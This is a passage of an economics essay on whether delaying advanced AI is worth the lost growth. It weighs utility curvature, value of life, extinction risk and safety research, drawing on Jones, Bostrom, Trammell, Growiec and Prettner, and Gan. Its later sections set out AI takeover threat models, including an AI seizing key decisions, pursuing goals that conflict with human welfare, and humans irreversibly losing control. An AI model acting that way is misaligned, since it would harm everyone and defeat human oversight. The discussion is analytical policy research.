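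r = ρ + γ(g − n)

Suppose γ is 4, ρ is 1 percent, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and the range of products grows by 1 percent a year. The interest rate is then 5 percent, the return that Lucas observed. People in this economy dislike risk as much as Barro's investors do, but they save as if γ were 2. Trammell prefers this explanation to Epstein–Zin preferences, which he finds more ad hoc.

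New products can raise the loss from a delay above the ceiling. With γ = 4 and Jones's figure for the value of a year of life, unlimited amounts of today's goods would raise the average American's utility by about 6 percent, and waiting a year for them would be as bad as losing 21 percent of that year's consumption. Doubling both consumption and the range of products would double utility, and waiting a year for that would be as bad as losing 63 percent of that year's consumption.

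The objection therefore matters a great deal if AI mainly brings new kinds of goods. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes an earlier abstract in which Trammell argues that growth models understate the benefits of growth because they treat new products as more of the old ones. But a new product raises the ceiling on utility only if it is different enough from existing ones. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because people could already buy two loaves. AI that makes existing software, legal advice or entertainment cheaper would mostly give people more of what they can already buy, while a treatment for an incurable disease would raise the ceiling.

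Trammell and Jones have tried to measure how much new goods and other improvements have mattered in the past. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. This value equals the utility of the rest of a person's life divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Interest rates show how fast marginal utility changes, so the growth of lifetime utility is

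growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States rose by 6.0 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. With a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1 percent and an average nominal interest rate of 4.7 percent, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, to about seven times its 1940 level. A second way of estimating the value of a life gives a fivefold rise. Applying a fixed utility function with a ceiling to consumption growth gives only a doubling. After inflation, the interest rate averaged 0.9 percent, which implies that marginal utility barely changed while consumption grew by about 2 percent a year.

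This result is too fragile to show that marginal utility will stay high. It relies on interest rates close to those on US Treasury bills. Trammell and Jones report that with a rate 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940, and Lucas's 5 percent return on capital is much nearer to that higher rate. In Trammell and Jones's main estimate, lifetime utility rose by 7.4 percent a year in the 1960s but has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, a period that brought the internet, smartphones and many new medicines. That fall would be surprising if new goods were driving the measure.

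Future interest rates can't easily settle the question either. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected an AI boom would try to borrow against it, raising interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), replies that if goods improve enough, a future dollar will buy more satisfaction, so people will want to save more and rates could fall. Rates could also fall for other reasons. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate drops to near zero and the stock premium widens from 6 to over 20 percentage points. A low interest rate during an AI boom would therefore not prove that marginal utility had stayed high.

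Judging by this evidence, new goods probably slow the decline in marginal utility but do not stop it. Savers have earned returns on capital well above any plausible rate of impatience, which suggests that they expect a dollar to matter less to them when they are richer. That leaves θ near the range of 1 to 2.5 that Lucas's figures allow. If growth jumps to 10 percent, the cost of a delay is then between about a third and nearly all of consumption during the delay.

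New goods also weaken the link between welfare and the growth rates in these calculations. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy where food production grows at 5 percent a year until somebody invents the string quartet, whose output grows at only 1 percent. People are better off because they have music as well as the same amount of food. But they gradually shift their spending to the slow-growing good, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. In the same way, AI could bring many valuable products while GDP growth stayed modest, and a delay would then cost more than the growth figures imply. If AI instead multiplies goods that people already have in plenty, the growth figures could overstate the cost of a delay.

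The objection implies a higher welfare cost for catastrophe as well as for delay. In the standard model, damage to a very rich society matters little because its members have so much left. Trammell points out that, with new goods, a dollar lost to climate change in a richer future could still matter a great deal. The same is true of a dollar lost to an AI disaster that strikes after the boom has begun.

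## Catastrophes that kill, and deaths that AI might prevent

Extinction is the worst outcome people fear from AI, and longer lives may be the greatest benefit they hope for. Power utility cannot be used to value either one, because it ranks amounts of consumption and does not define a value for being dead.

### Losses close to 100 percent

The simplest approach would treat extinction as the loss of all consumption. To show what this implies, the table gives the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avoid a 1 percent chance of a larger permanent loss. These figures and the other worked examples below are illustrations.

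| Loss to avoid | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 55% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 50% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 6.7% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At γ = 4, the factor (1 − b)^(1−γ) in Barro's formula is 1,000 for a 90 percent loss and a million for a 99 percent loss. It grows without limit as the loss approaches 100 percent, so people would pay everything they have to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of a total loss. They would do the same at any γ of 1 or more, even with Epstein–Zin preferences, because γ still determines how heavily the worst outcomes count. They would pay less only if γ were below 1. At γ = 0.5, for example, they would pay 2 percent of what they have to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

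People accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit when they drive to work, so they don't act as if avoiding any chance of death were worth everything they own.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the formula can fail even if nobody assigns a positive probability to total loss. His result, the dismal theorem, came from work on climate change, where limited data cannot rule out extreme warming. If the probability of extreme losses shrinks too slowly as the losses grow, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. The formula then implies that people should give up almost all they have today to make the future slightly safer.

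Suppose the chance of keeping less than a share c of consumption after a disaster is proportional to c^α when c is small. The average of c^(1−γ) is then infinite when γ − 1 is at least α. If α is 3.5, the welfare cost becomes infinite at γ = 4.5, as it did on Barro and Jin's curve for GDP.

An infinite welfare cost is a better reason to doubt the formula than to spend without limit. The result depends on how utility behaves when consumption is almost zero, and we have no data on that from any economy. Weitzman limited the loss by putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, and found that the answer depended heavily on the value he chose.

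### Putting a finite cost on death

Economists can estimate a finite value for a life from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses this figure for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, so he values a year of life at $250,000.

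That value fixes the constant, ū, that he adds to power utility, with being dead counted as zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

For log utility, the formula is ū + log c. Dividing u(c) by marginal utility converts it into units of consumption, and dividing again by c gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1)

With American consumption today set to 1, v is about 6, so ū is 6 under log utility, 7 at γ = 2, and 6.33 at γ = 4.

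Extinction now reduces utility by 6 units a year instead of an infinite amount. A chance q of extinction is as bad as permanently losing a fraction x of consumption, where u(1 − x) = (1 − q)u(1). The table assumes that consumption would otherwise stay constant.

| Chance of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 45% | 38% | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 54% |
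| 100% | 99.8% | 86% | 63% |

Avoiding a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth between 5 and 6 percent of consumption whatever γ is, because the constant sets the value of avoiding small risks. The choice of γ matters only for larger risks.

The last row shows a weakness of the method. At γ = 4, death is only as bad as losing 63 percent of consumption, which implies that anyone living on less than about $15,000 a year would be better off dead. Most people in history have lived on far less and wanted to go on living. A 64 percent fall, like those in Germany and Greece, the largest in Barro's sample, would be slightly worse than death for an average American. The level of consumption below which death would be better is about $5,700 a year at γ = 2 and about $100 under log utility.

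The repaired formula is therefore reasonable for small risks and for gains from today's living standards, but not for deep poverty. Combining Barro's γ of 4 with an American value of life would give badly wrong estimates for the collapses his result depends on.

The calibration also applies the price of a small personal risk to the death of everyone at once. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for this view: having children protects a family line against individual deaths but not against an event that kills everybody. If they are right, the figures in the table are too low.

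### Lost consumption and lost lives

Most catastrophes would make some people poorer and kill others. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck express the deaths as an equivalent fall in consumption, so that one calculation can include both harms. They use the value of a statistical life to estimate that people would give up 10 percent or more of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics.

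Barro's 24 percent figure excludes deaths, which could add a great deal to it. Suppose a war kills 3 percent of a population, about the share of the world's people who died in the Second World War. With the constant added and γ at 4, these deaths are as bad for the people alive when the war begins as a permanent 13 percent fall in consumption.

Martin and Pindyck also found that the danger of an economic collapse raises what people would pay to avoid pandemics, and vice versa. Their earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), explains why a society should not judge such threats one at a time. If people would give up 60 percent of their consumption to remove either of two threats, they cannot give up 120 percent to remove both. Even if each project to avert a threat passes a cost-benefit test on its own, carrying out all of them may be a mistake.

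Spending on AI safety therefore competes with spending on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and a large willingness to pay for one of the three doesn't determine how to divide the money among them.

### Forty years of growth for a one-in-three risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In his first model, a planner chooses how many years, T, to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g = 10 percent and brings a δ = 1 percent chance of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever.

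The chance of survival is e^(−δT), and consumption afterwards is e^(gT) times today's level. The planner therefore picks the T that maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year puts a share δ of the value of life at risk and adds g to consumption. In units of yearly consumption, the expected loss is δv(c) and the gain is g. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. The planner stops when

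v(c) = g/δ

With these numbers, g/δ is 10 and v starts at 6. Under log utility, v equals 6 + log c, so log c must rise by 4 for v to reach 10. This means consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

At higher values of γ, v reaches 10 much sooner. The table's last column shows the risk-free rise in consumption that would be as good as the whole gamble.

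| γ | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Years of AI | Chance of extinction | Equally good risk-free gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% | 5% |

Even under log utility, a two-thirds chance of 55 times as much consumption is worth only about as much as a certain doubling. The planner continues until one more year would bring no net gain, so the last years of the gamble add very little. Stopping much earlier would avoid a lot of risk and lose only part of the benefit. After 20 years, for example, the chance of extinction would be 18 percent, and the gamble would already be worth as much as a certain 73 percent increase in consumption.

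The result is also very sensitive to δ. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner never starts the AI. The planner's decision changes at about 1.7 percent. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and no evidence about AI is precise enough to tell 1 percent from 2. The 40-year figure therefore helps explain log utility, but it isn't useful as an estimate of how much risk is worth taking.

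In this model, waiting does not make AI safer. Jones recognizes that it might be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk.

### When AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, which produced the acceptable extinction risks in the last section, the planner either adopts AI and accepts a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI raises growth to 10 percent and may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows how much the largest risk worth accepting rises when AI also lengthens lives.

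| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives have this effect because extinction and ordinary mortality are both risks of death, so the planner can trade one directly for the other. Jones discounts future utility by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate. Halving the death rate raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to 67, and a 25 percent chance of extinction brings the expected length back to 50. A planner who ignored growth would therefore still accept an extinction risk of up to 25 percent.

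Extra consumption adds little once γ is 2 or more, because utility has a ceiling. When γ = 2 and AI also halves the death rate, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 29 to 30 percent, so nearly all of AI's value comes from medicine.

This weakens the argument that a rich society loses little from a delay. That argument is about consumption, and an extra year of life does not become less valuable because people have plenty of goods. Someone with a high γ could reasonably accept a delay to the economic boom and still want the cures soon. However, halving the death rate is an assumption, and AI could produce fast growth without achieving it.

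### Spending to lower the risk

In Jones's 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, society can spend money to reduce the risk. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans reduced economic activity and in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

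The value of a statistical life supports the comparison. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average American income. Spread over ten years, that would be about 11 percent of income each year.

How much a society should spend on AI safety depends on how much the money lowers the risk. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. This argument is stronger than one that relies on the distant future, but nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of AI safety research removes. The pandemic is therefore an imperfect guide, because people could see infections fall when they stayed at home.

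### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner allow the danger to appear long after AI arrives. They divide the chance of disaster, often called p(doom), into four steps:

- p₁ is the chance that AI becomes better than people at every economically valuable task.
- p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
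- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when circumstances change.

The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four chances are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent, and the chance of a takeover that ends in lasting abundance is 6 percent. If such an AI is certain to arrive, a takeover is 80 percent likely, and the last two chances are 10 percent each, p(doom) is 15 percent but the chance of abundance is 65 percent. Both examples come from their table of illustrations. Two people with similar estimates of p(doom) can therefore expect very different benefits from AI, and should disagree about how much a delay would reduce welfare.

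Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI takeover could end badly. The AI might give no weight to human survival and use up the resources that people need. Its idea of human welfare might be too narrow, leaving out something vital such as fresh water, or so broad that it includes something deadly. Fast growth might have side effects that build up for years before they become dangerous. The AI might also stop working after people depend on it for everything.

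Because disaster can come late, the result depends on how heavily the planner discounts the future. At a discount rate ρ of 2 percent, extinction after 100 years removes 14 percent of the present value of a constant stream of utility that would otherwise last forever. It removes 82 percent at 0.2 percent, the lowest rate considered, and less than 1 percent at 5 percent, the highest. A planner who discounts heavily might accept certain extinction in a century in return for a rapid boom now, which seems a good reason not to discount heavily in this decision.

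Growiec and Prettner use values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1. With γ above 1, their planner would pay a lot to lower even a small risk of extinction, and may choose not to develop the AI if the risk can't be removed entirely. The planner would accept the gamble only if γ is 1 or less, where utility has no ceiling, but even then would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

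Their model ties the benefits of AI to its danger by assuming that growth can explode only if AI takes over decisions, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down. Without a takeover, consumption in the model grows at 1.75 percent a year. If AI could raise growth to 5 or 10 percent while people kept control, a society could have much of the boom without most of the risk, and giving up AI altogether would be a much worse choice than it is in their model.

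### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any calculation about delaying AI should count these deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

He counts only the interests of people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

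(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on very long lives and on weighting distant years as heavily as next year. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people lived 1,400 years but discounted the future at 3 percent, the rate in many of Bostrom's examples, the limit would be 44 percent. It would rise to 72 percent if life after AI were also twice as good as life today. These limits are still high, and the 44 percent limit is not far from what Jones finds when AI lengthens life.

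A choice between now and never is less relevant to a pause than a choice of date. Bostrom therefore lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it declines, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best not to wait. The table shows the best delay in years, without discounting.

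| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The longest delays are justified only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. A delay of a year or two, like the one Amodei proposes, is about right in several of these cases.

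Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of human-level work exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing the system widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would extend the pause if the system kept failing safety tests.

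### Aversion to risking one's life

The life expectancy calculation treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. To allow for this, Bostrom applies power utility to the length and quality of life instead of to consumption. He takes a γ of 0.26 from studies in health economics. This γ measures aversion to gambles with years of life, so it is not comparable with Barro's 4.

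At this γ, the 97 percent limit drops to 93 percent. The effect on timing is somewhat larger. Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year, life after AI is twice as good, and the discount rate is 3 percent. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay lengthens from 6.7 years to about 8.4. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about a year.

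A higher γ would change the result much more. The limit of 97 percent would fall to 83 percent at γ = 0.5 and to 30 percent at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 or more, immediate death would again be infinitely bad, and no gain in lifespan could justify any risk of it. Bostrom's approach therefore has the same weakness as the consumption formula and gives finite answers only because his γ is below 1. The studies behind that γ covered ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about a gamble between dying now and living for a thousand years.

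### What the count leaves out

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He objects that the calculation ignores future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is his guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's main calculation does add up years of life without accounting for how people value them, whereas the value of a statistical life comes from choices that people make about risk.

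Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, which he finds shocking. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the surgery comparison, the patient chooses whether to have the operation, but most of the people whom superintelligence would affect have no similar choice.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he expects it roughly to cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. In reply to similar criticisms, he has said that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but he thinks it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated view implies. He also warns in the paper that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, and says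 that his results do not support any particular policy.

His defence is fair but incomplete, because the average doesn't show who gains. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

The argument also depends on AI being the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom shows that waiting does less harm if effective anti-ageing treatments arrive without superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely that is. Slow clinical trials do not remove the harm from delay. If treatments would take ten years to develop after a launch, postponing the launch by a year still postpones the treatments by a year, and the people they would have saved in that year die.

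### People not yet born

Counting future people can reverse the conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity eventually settled other parts of the universe. A delay would lose only some of the future lives that extinction would lose. If the future could last a billion years, a one-percentage-point risk of extinction is an expected loss of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

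Jones reaches a less cautious result with a low discount rate if AI reduces mortality. At γ = 2, if AI brings infinite consumption but does not change the death rate, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk of extinction from 7 percent to 3 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

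These conclusions differ because Jones compares using AI with never using it, rather than with using it later. Giving up AI deprives every later generation of a longer life. After a delay, later generations still get the longer lives, and only the people who die in the meantime miss out. Giving weight to future people therefore favours waiting if the delay lowers the risk, but it may favour taking a large risk if the alternative is to give up AI forever.

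Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that policy should usually benefit the billions of people alive today and those who will soon be born. In his view, speculation about what may happen in millions of years should not make their interests count for almost nothing. Governments mostly do as he recommends and spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. But they also plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, which would make little sense if future people counted for nothing.

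## How much risk a year of delay must remove to pay for itself

Suppose AI brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster that permanently halves consumption, and waiting a year would lower that chance. If γ is 2, the delay must lower it by 7.8 percentage points, more than three-quarters of the risk, to make up for the lost year. If γ is 4, 2.7 points is enough.

These break-even figures, like the other worked examples below, are illustrations. They assume the same growth rates as before (2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it) and a ρ of 2 percent. They apply only to disasters that people survive, because counting deaths would also require putting a value on life.

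### The break-even formula

As in the calculation of the delay-period cost, set consumption today to 1 and measure utility by its shortfall below the ceiling. If AI arrives on time and nothing goes wrong, the discounted shortfall is 1/K, where K = ρ + (γ − 1)G. A disaster that cuts consumption by a share b multiplies the shortfall by M = (1 − b)^(1−γ). If its probability is q, the expected shortfall is

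[1 + q(M − 1)]/K

If AI arrives D years late with a lower probability of disaster, q′, people first live through D years of slower growth. The expected shortfall is then

(1 − e^(−κD))/κ + e^(−κD)[1 + q′(M − 1)]/K

where κ = ρ + (γ − 1)g. Setting the two equal gives the fall in probability that makes the delay exactly worthwhile:

q − q′ = (e^(κD) − 1)(K/κ − 1 − q(M − 1))/(M − 1)

Under log utility, with L = −ln(1 − b), the same steps give

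q − q′ = (e^(ρD) − 1)[(G − g)/(ρL) − q]

The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay must take off a 10 percent risk.

| γ | 29% of consumption lost | 50% lost | 75% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 13.1 | 2.7 | none | none |

If a figure is above 10, the delay cannot be worthwhile, because it would have to remove more than the entire 10 percent risk. Every figure for a 29 percent loss, the average fall in Barro's data, is above 10, and so is the figure for a 50 percent loss under log utility. In the latter case, a 10 percent chance of losing half of consumption is as bad as a certain loss of 6.7 percent, while the delay alone costs 7.6 percent of consumption on the path with AI on time.

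"None" means that delay is worthwhile even if the risk stays at 10 percent. In these cases AI is so dangerous that people would be better off without it. At γ = 3, they would want an AI that might destroy 90 percent of consumption only if the probability of that loss were below 2.7 percent, and at γ = 4 only if it were below 0.3 percent. The same reasoning would favour waiting another year for as long as the risk stayed too high.

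Longer delays must remove more risk to be worthwhile. For a disaster that halves consumption, a two-year delay has to lower the probability by 16 percentage points at γ = 2 and by 5.7 points at γ = 4, so only the second reduction is possible. A six-week delay has to lower it by 0.9 points at γ = 2 and by 0.3 points at γ = 4. The date when AI would otherwise arrive doesn't change these figures, because a later date postpones the disaster and the boom equally.

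### Does the boom survive the disaster?

The formula assumes that growth continues at 10 percent after the disaster. An economy that loses half its consumption therefore returns to its starting level within seven years, and within nine it is richer than it would have been without AI. This recovery is unusually fast for a catastrophe, and it makes the break-even figures high.

Suppose instead that the disaster halves consumption and also ends the boom, so that growth returns to 2 percent. M in the formula becomes M × K/κ, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes only 1.5 points of risk at γ = 1, 1.2 points at γ = 2 or 0.6 points at γ = 3. At γ = 4, postponing the disaster is just enough to justify the delay, even if no risk is removed. This assumption matters more than the choice of γ. Under log utility, removing less than a sixth of the risk now justifies a delay that no reduction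 in risk could justify when the boom survived the disaster.

If the economy later regained half of what it lost, as in the average disaster that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the lasting loss would be 25 percent instead of 50. With the boom intact and γ at 4, the break-even would rise from 2.7 to 17 points. This overstates the increase, because the calculation leaves out the harm done before the recovery.

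The less AI raises growth, the less risk a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile. If AI added only half a percentage point to growth, and the main table's other assumptions held, the delay would have to reduce risk by 0.5 percentage points at γ = 1 and 0.1 percentage points at γ = 2. But AI that couldn't raise growth by more than that probably couldn't halve consumption either. Anyone who expects modest benefits but a high level of danger needs to explain how the same technology could produce both.

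### Two reasons why a higher γ favours delay

Under power utility, a higher γ makes people more afraid of the disaster. A 10 percent chance of losing half of consumption is as bad as a certain loss of 6.7 percent at γ = 1 and 16 percent at γ = 4. A higher γ also makes people care less about the boom. Both effects lower the break-even risk reduction.

Growiec and Prettner find a similar pattern when the danger is extinction and the yearly risk grows with consumption, up to a limit. Faster growth makes their planner accept noticeably more risk only if γ is 1 or less.

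Under Epstein–Zin preferences, γ governs the welfare loss from the disaster and θ governs the loss from waiting for the boom. The table shows how much risk a year of delay must remove to break even when the disaster halves consumption but leaves the boom intact.

| γ (dislike of risk) | θ (dislike of uneven consumption) | Points of risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
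| 4 | 4 | 2.7 |

Most of the fall from 11.5 to 2.7 comes from raising γ. Raising θ alone hardly helps the case for delay, because someone who cares less about the boom but doesn't mind risk has little reason to wait.

For larger disasters, θ can determine whether delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. When the loss is 90 percent and γ and θ are both 4, delay is worthwhile even if it removes no risk. With γ at 4 and θ at 1, people want the boom despite the danger, and a year's delay must remove 1.4 percentage points of risk. With Barro's own values, including θ at 0.5 and ρ at 5.2 percent, the break-even is about 5 points for a disaster that halves consumption. A person with his preferences would therefore accept a year's delay that cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, but not one that cut it only to 7.5 percent.

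### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

The formula does not imply that a delay lowers the risk, which depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from living with a technology and accumulates for as long as people have it, as with stocks of nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing something new whose effects nobody knows yet.

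Slower technological progress increases state risk because people spend longer at each dangerous level of technology. If the danger at level A is δ(A) a year, and technology advances at speed v, the total risk is the sum of δ(A)/v over all the levels society passes through. Stopping altogether is the worst choice for state risk, because a society that stays at any level with a positive yearly risk will eventually have a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

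For transition risk, they assume the yearly danger is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) measures how much more dangerous it is to introduce several new technologies at once. The table shows what happens if progress slows to half speed, so every stage lasts twice as long.

| ζ | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | unchanged | doubles |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | rises by 41% |
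| 1 | halves | unchanged |
| 2 | falls by 75% | halves |

Slowing down reduces the total risk only if ζ is above 1, which means that running two experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after the other. This seems plausible for AI if researchers need the results from one model before they can safely build the next, but nobody has measured ζ. In Jones's model of AI risk, ζ is 1, so the speed of development doesn't affect the total risk, and only stopping reduces it.

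Policy can change these results because, in the same paper, richer societies give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, even if technology keeps becoming more dangerous. When governments respond optimally, faster progress lowers transition risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β > 1 measures how strongly risk responds to restrictions. At γ = 2, this threshold is above 2. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and may well be high.

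This is a good argument against slowing technology in general, but a weaker one against a pause in AI. It applies to a balanced slowdown of everything that affects the danger, including the tools that make people safer. Pausing the most capable models while safety research continues would change that balance. The result also depends on governments restricting dangerous technology when they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it, and that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

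The 10 percent risk in the break-even table comes with AI's arrival, however fast AI is developed. A year of delay lowers that risk only if people use the year to learn how to reduce it.

### What a year of safety research might achieve

Gan models this directly. He covers the period between an AI that can do all of software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The monthly danger at any time is

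(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge and step hazard is his name for transition risk. Raising S by 0.69 halves the danger from every later model.

Under the policy that reduces customers' services over five years by 13 percent, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It keeps using the other seven-eighths for safety research, which leaves no computing power for customers until development is complete. Every advance arrives exactly a year late, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent.

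The fall from 75 to 8 percent depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody knows. He takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project, which judged that a system of outside safety assessors could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the same result, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The 8 percent outcome assumes research is only 69 percent as productive as that. Gan calls his inputs "judgments, not estimates", so the model shows what the AI Futures Project's beliefs imply but provides no independent evidence for them.

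He also assumes that lessons from early models still apply to later ones. In a simpler version, where the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing power to safety, the risk falls by 60 points. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete as models improve, the risk falls by only 44 points.

The break-even formula allows a rough comparison between these falls in risk and the welfare lost to the delay. In the next table, loss of control halves consumption but leaves the boom intact, an assumption that favours the case against delay. For lower starting risks, the risk at every date is scaled down in proportion. The middle columns show how many percentage points of risk a year's delay removes under Gan's policy and under the AI Futures Project's original judgement.

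| Risk at full speed | Removed: Gan's policy | Removed: original judgement | Needed at γ = 1 | Needed at γ = 2 | Needed at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67 | 35 | 10.1 | 5.1 | none |
| 25% | 23 | 15 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

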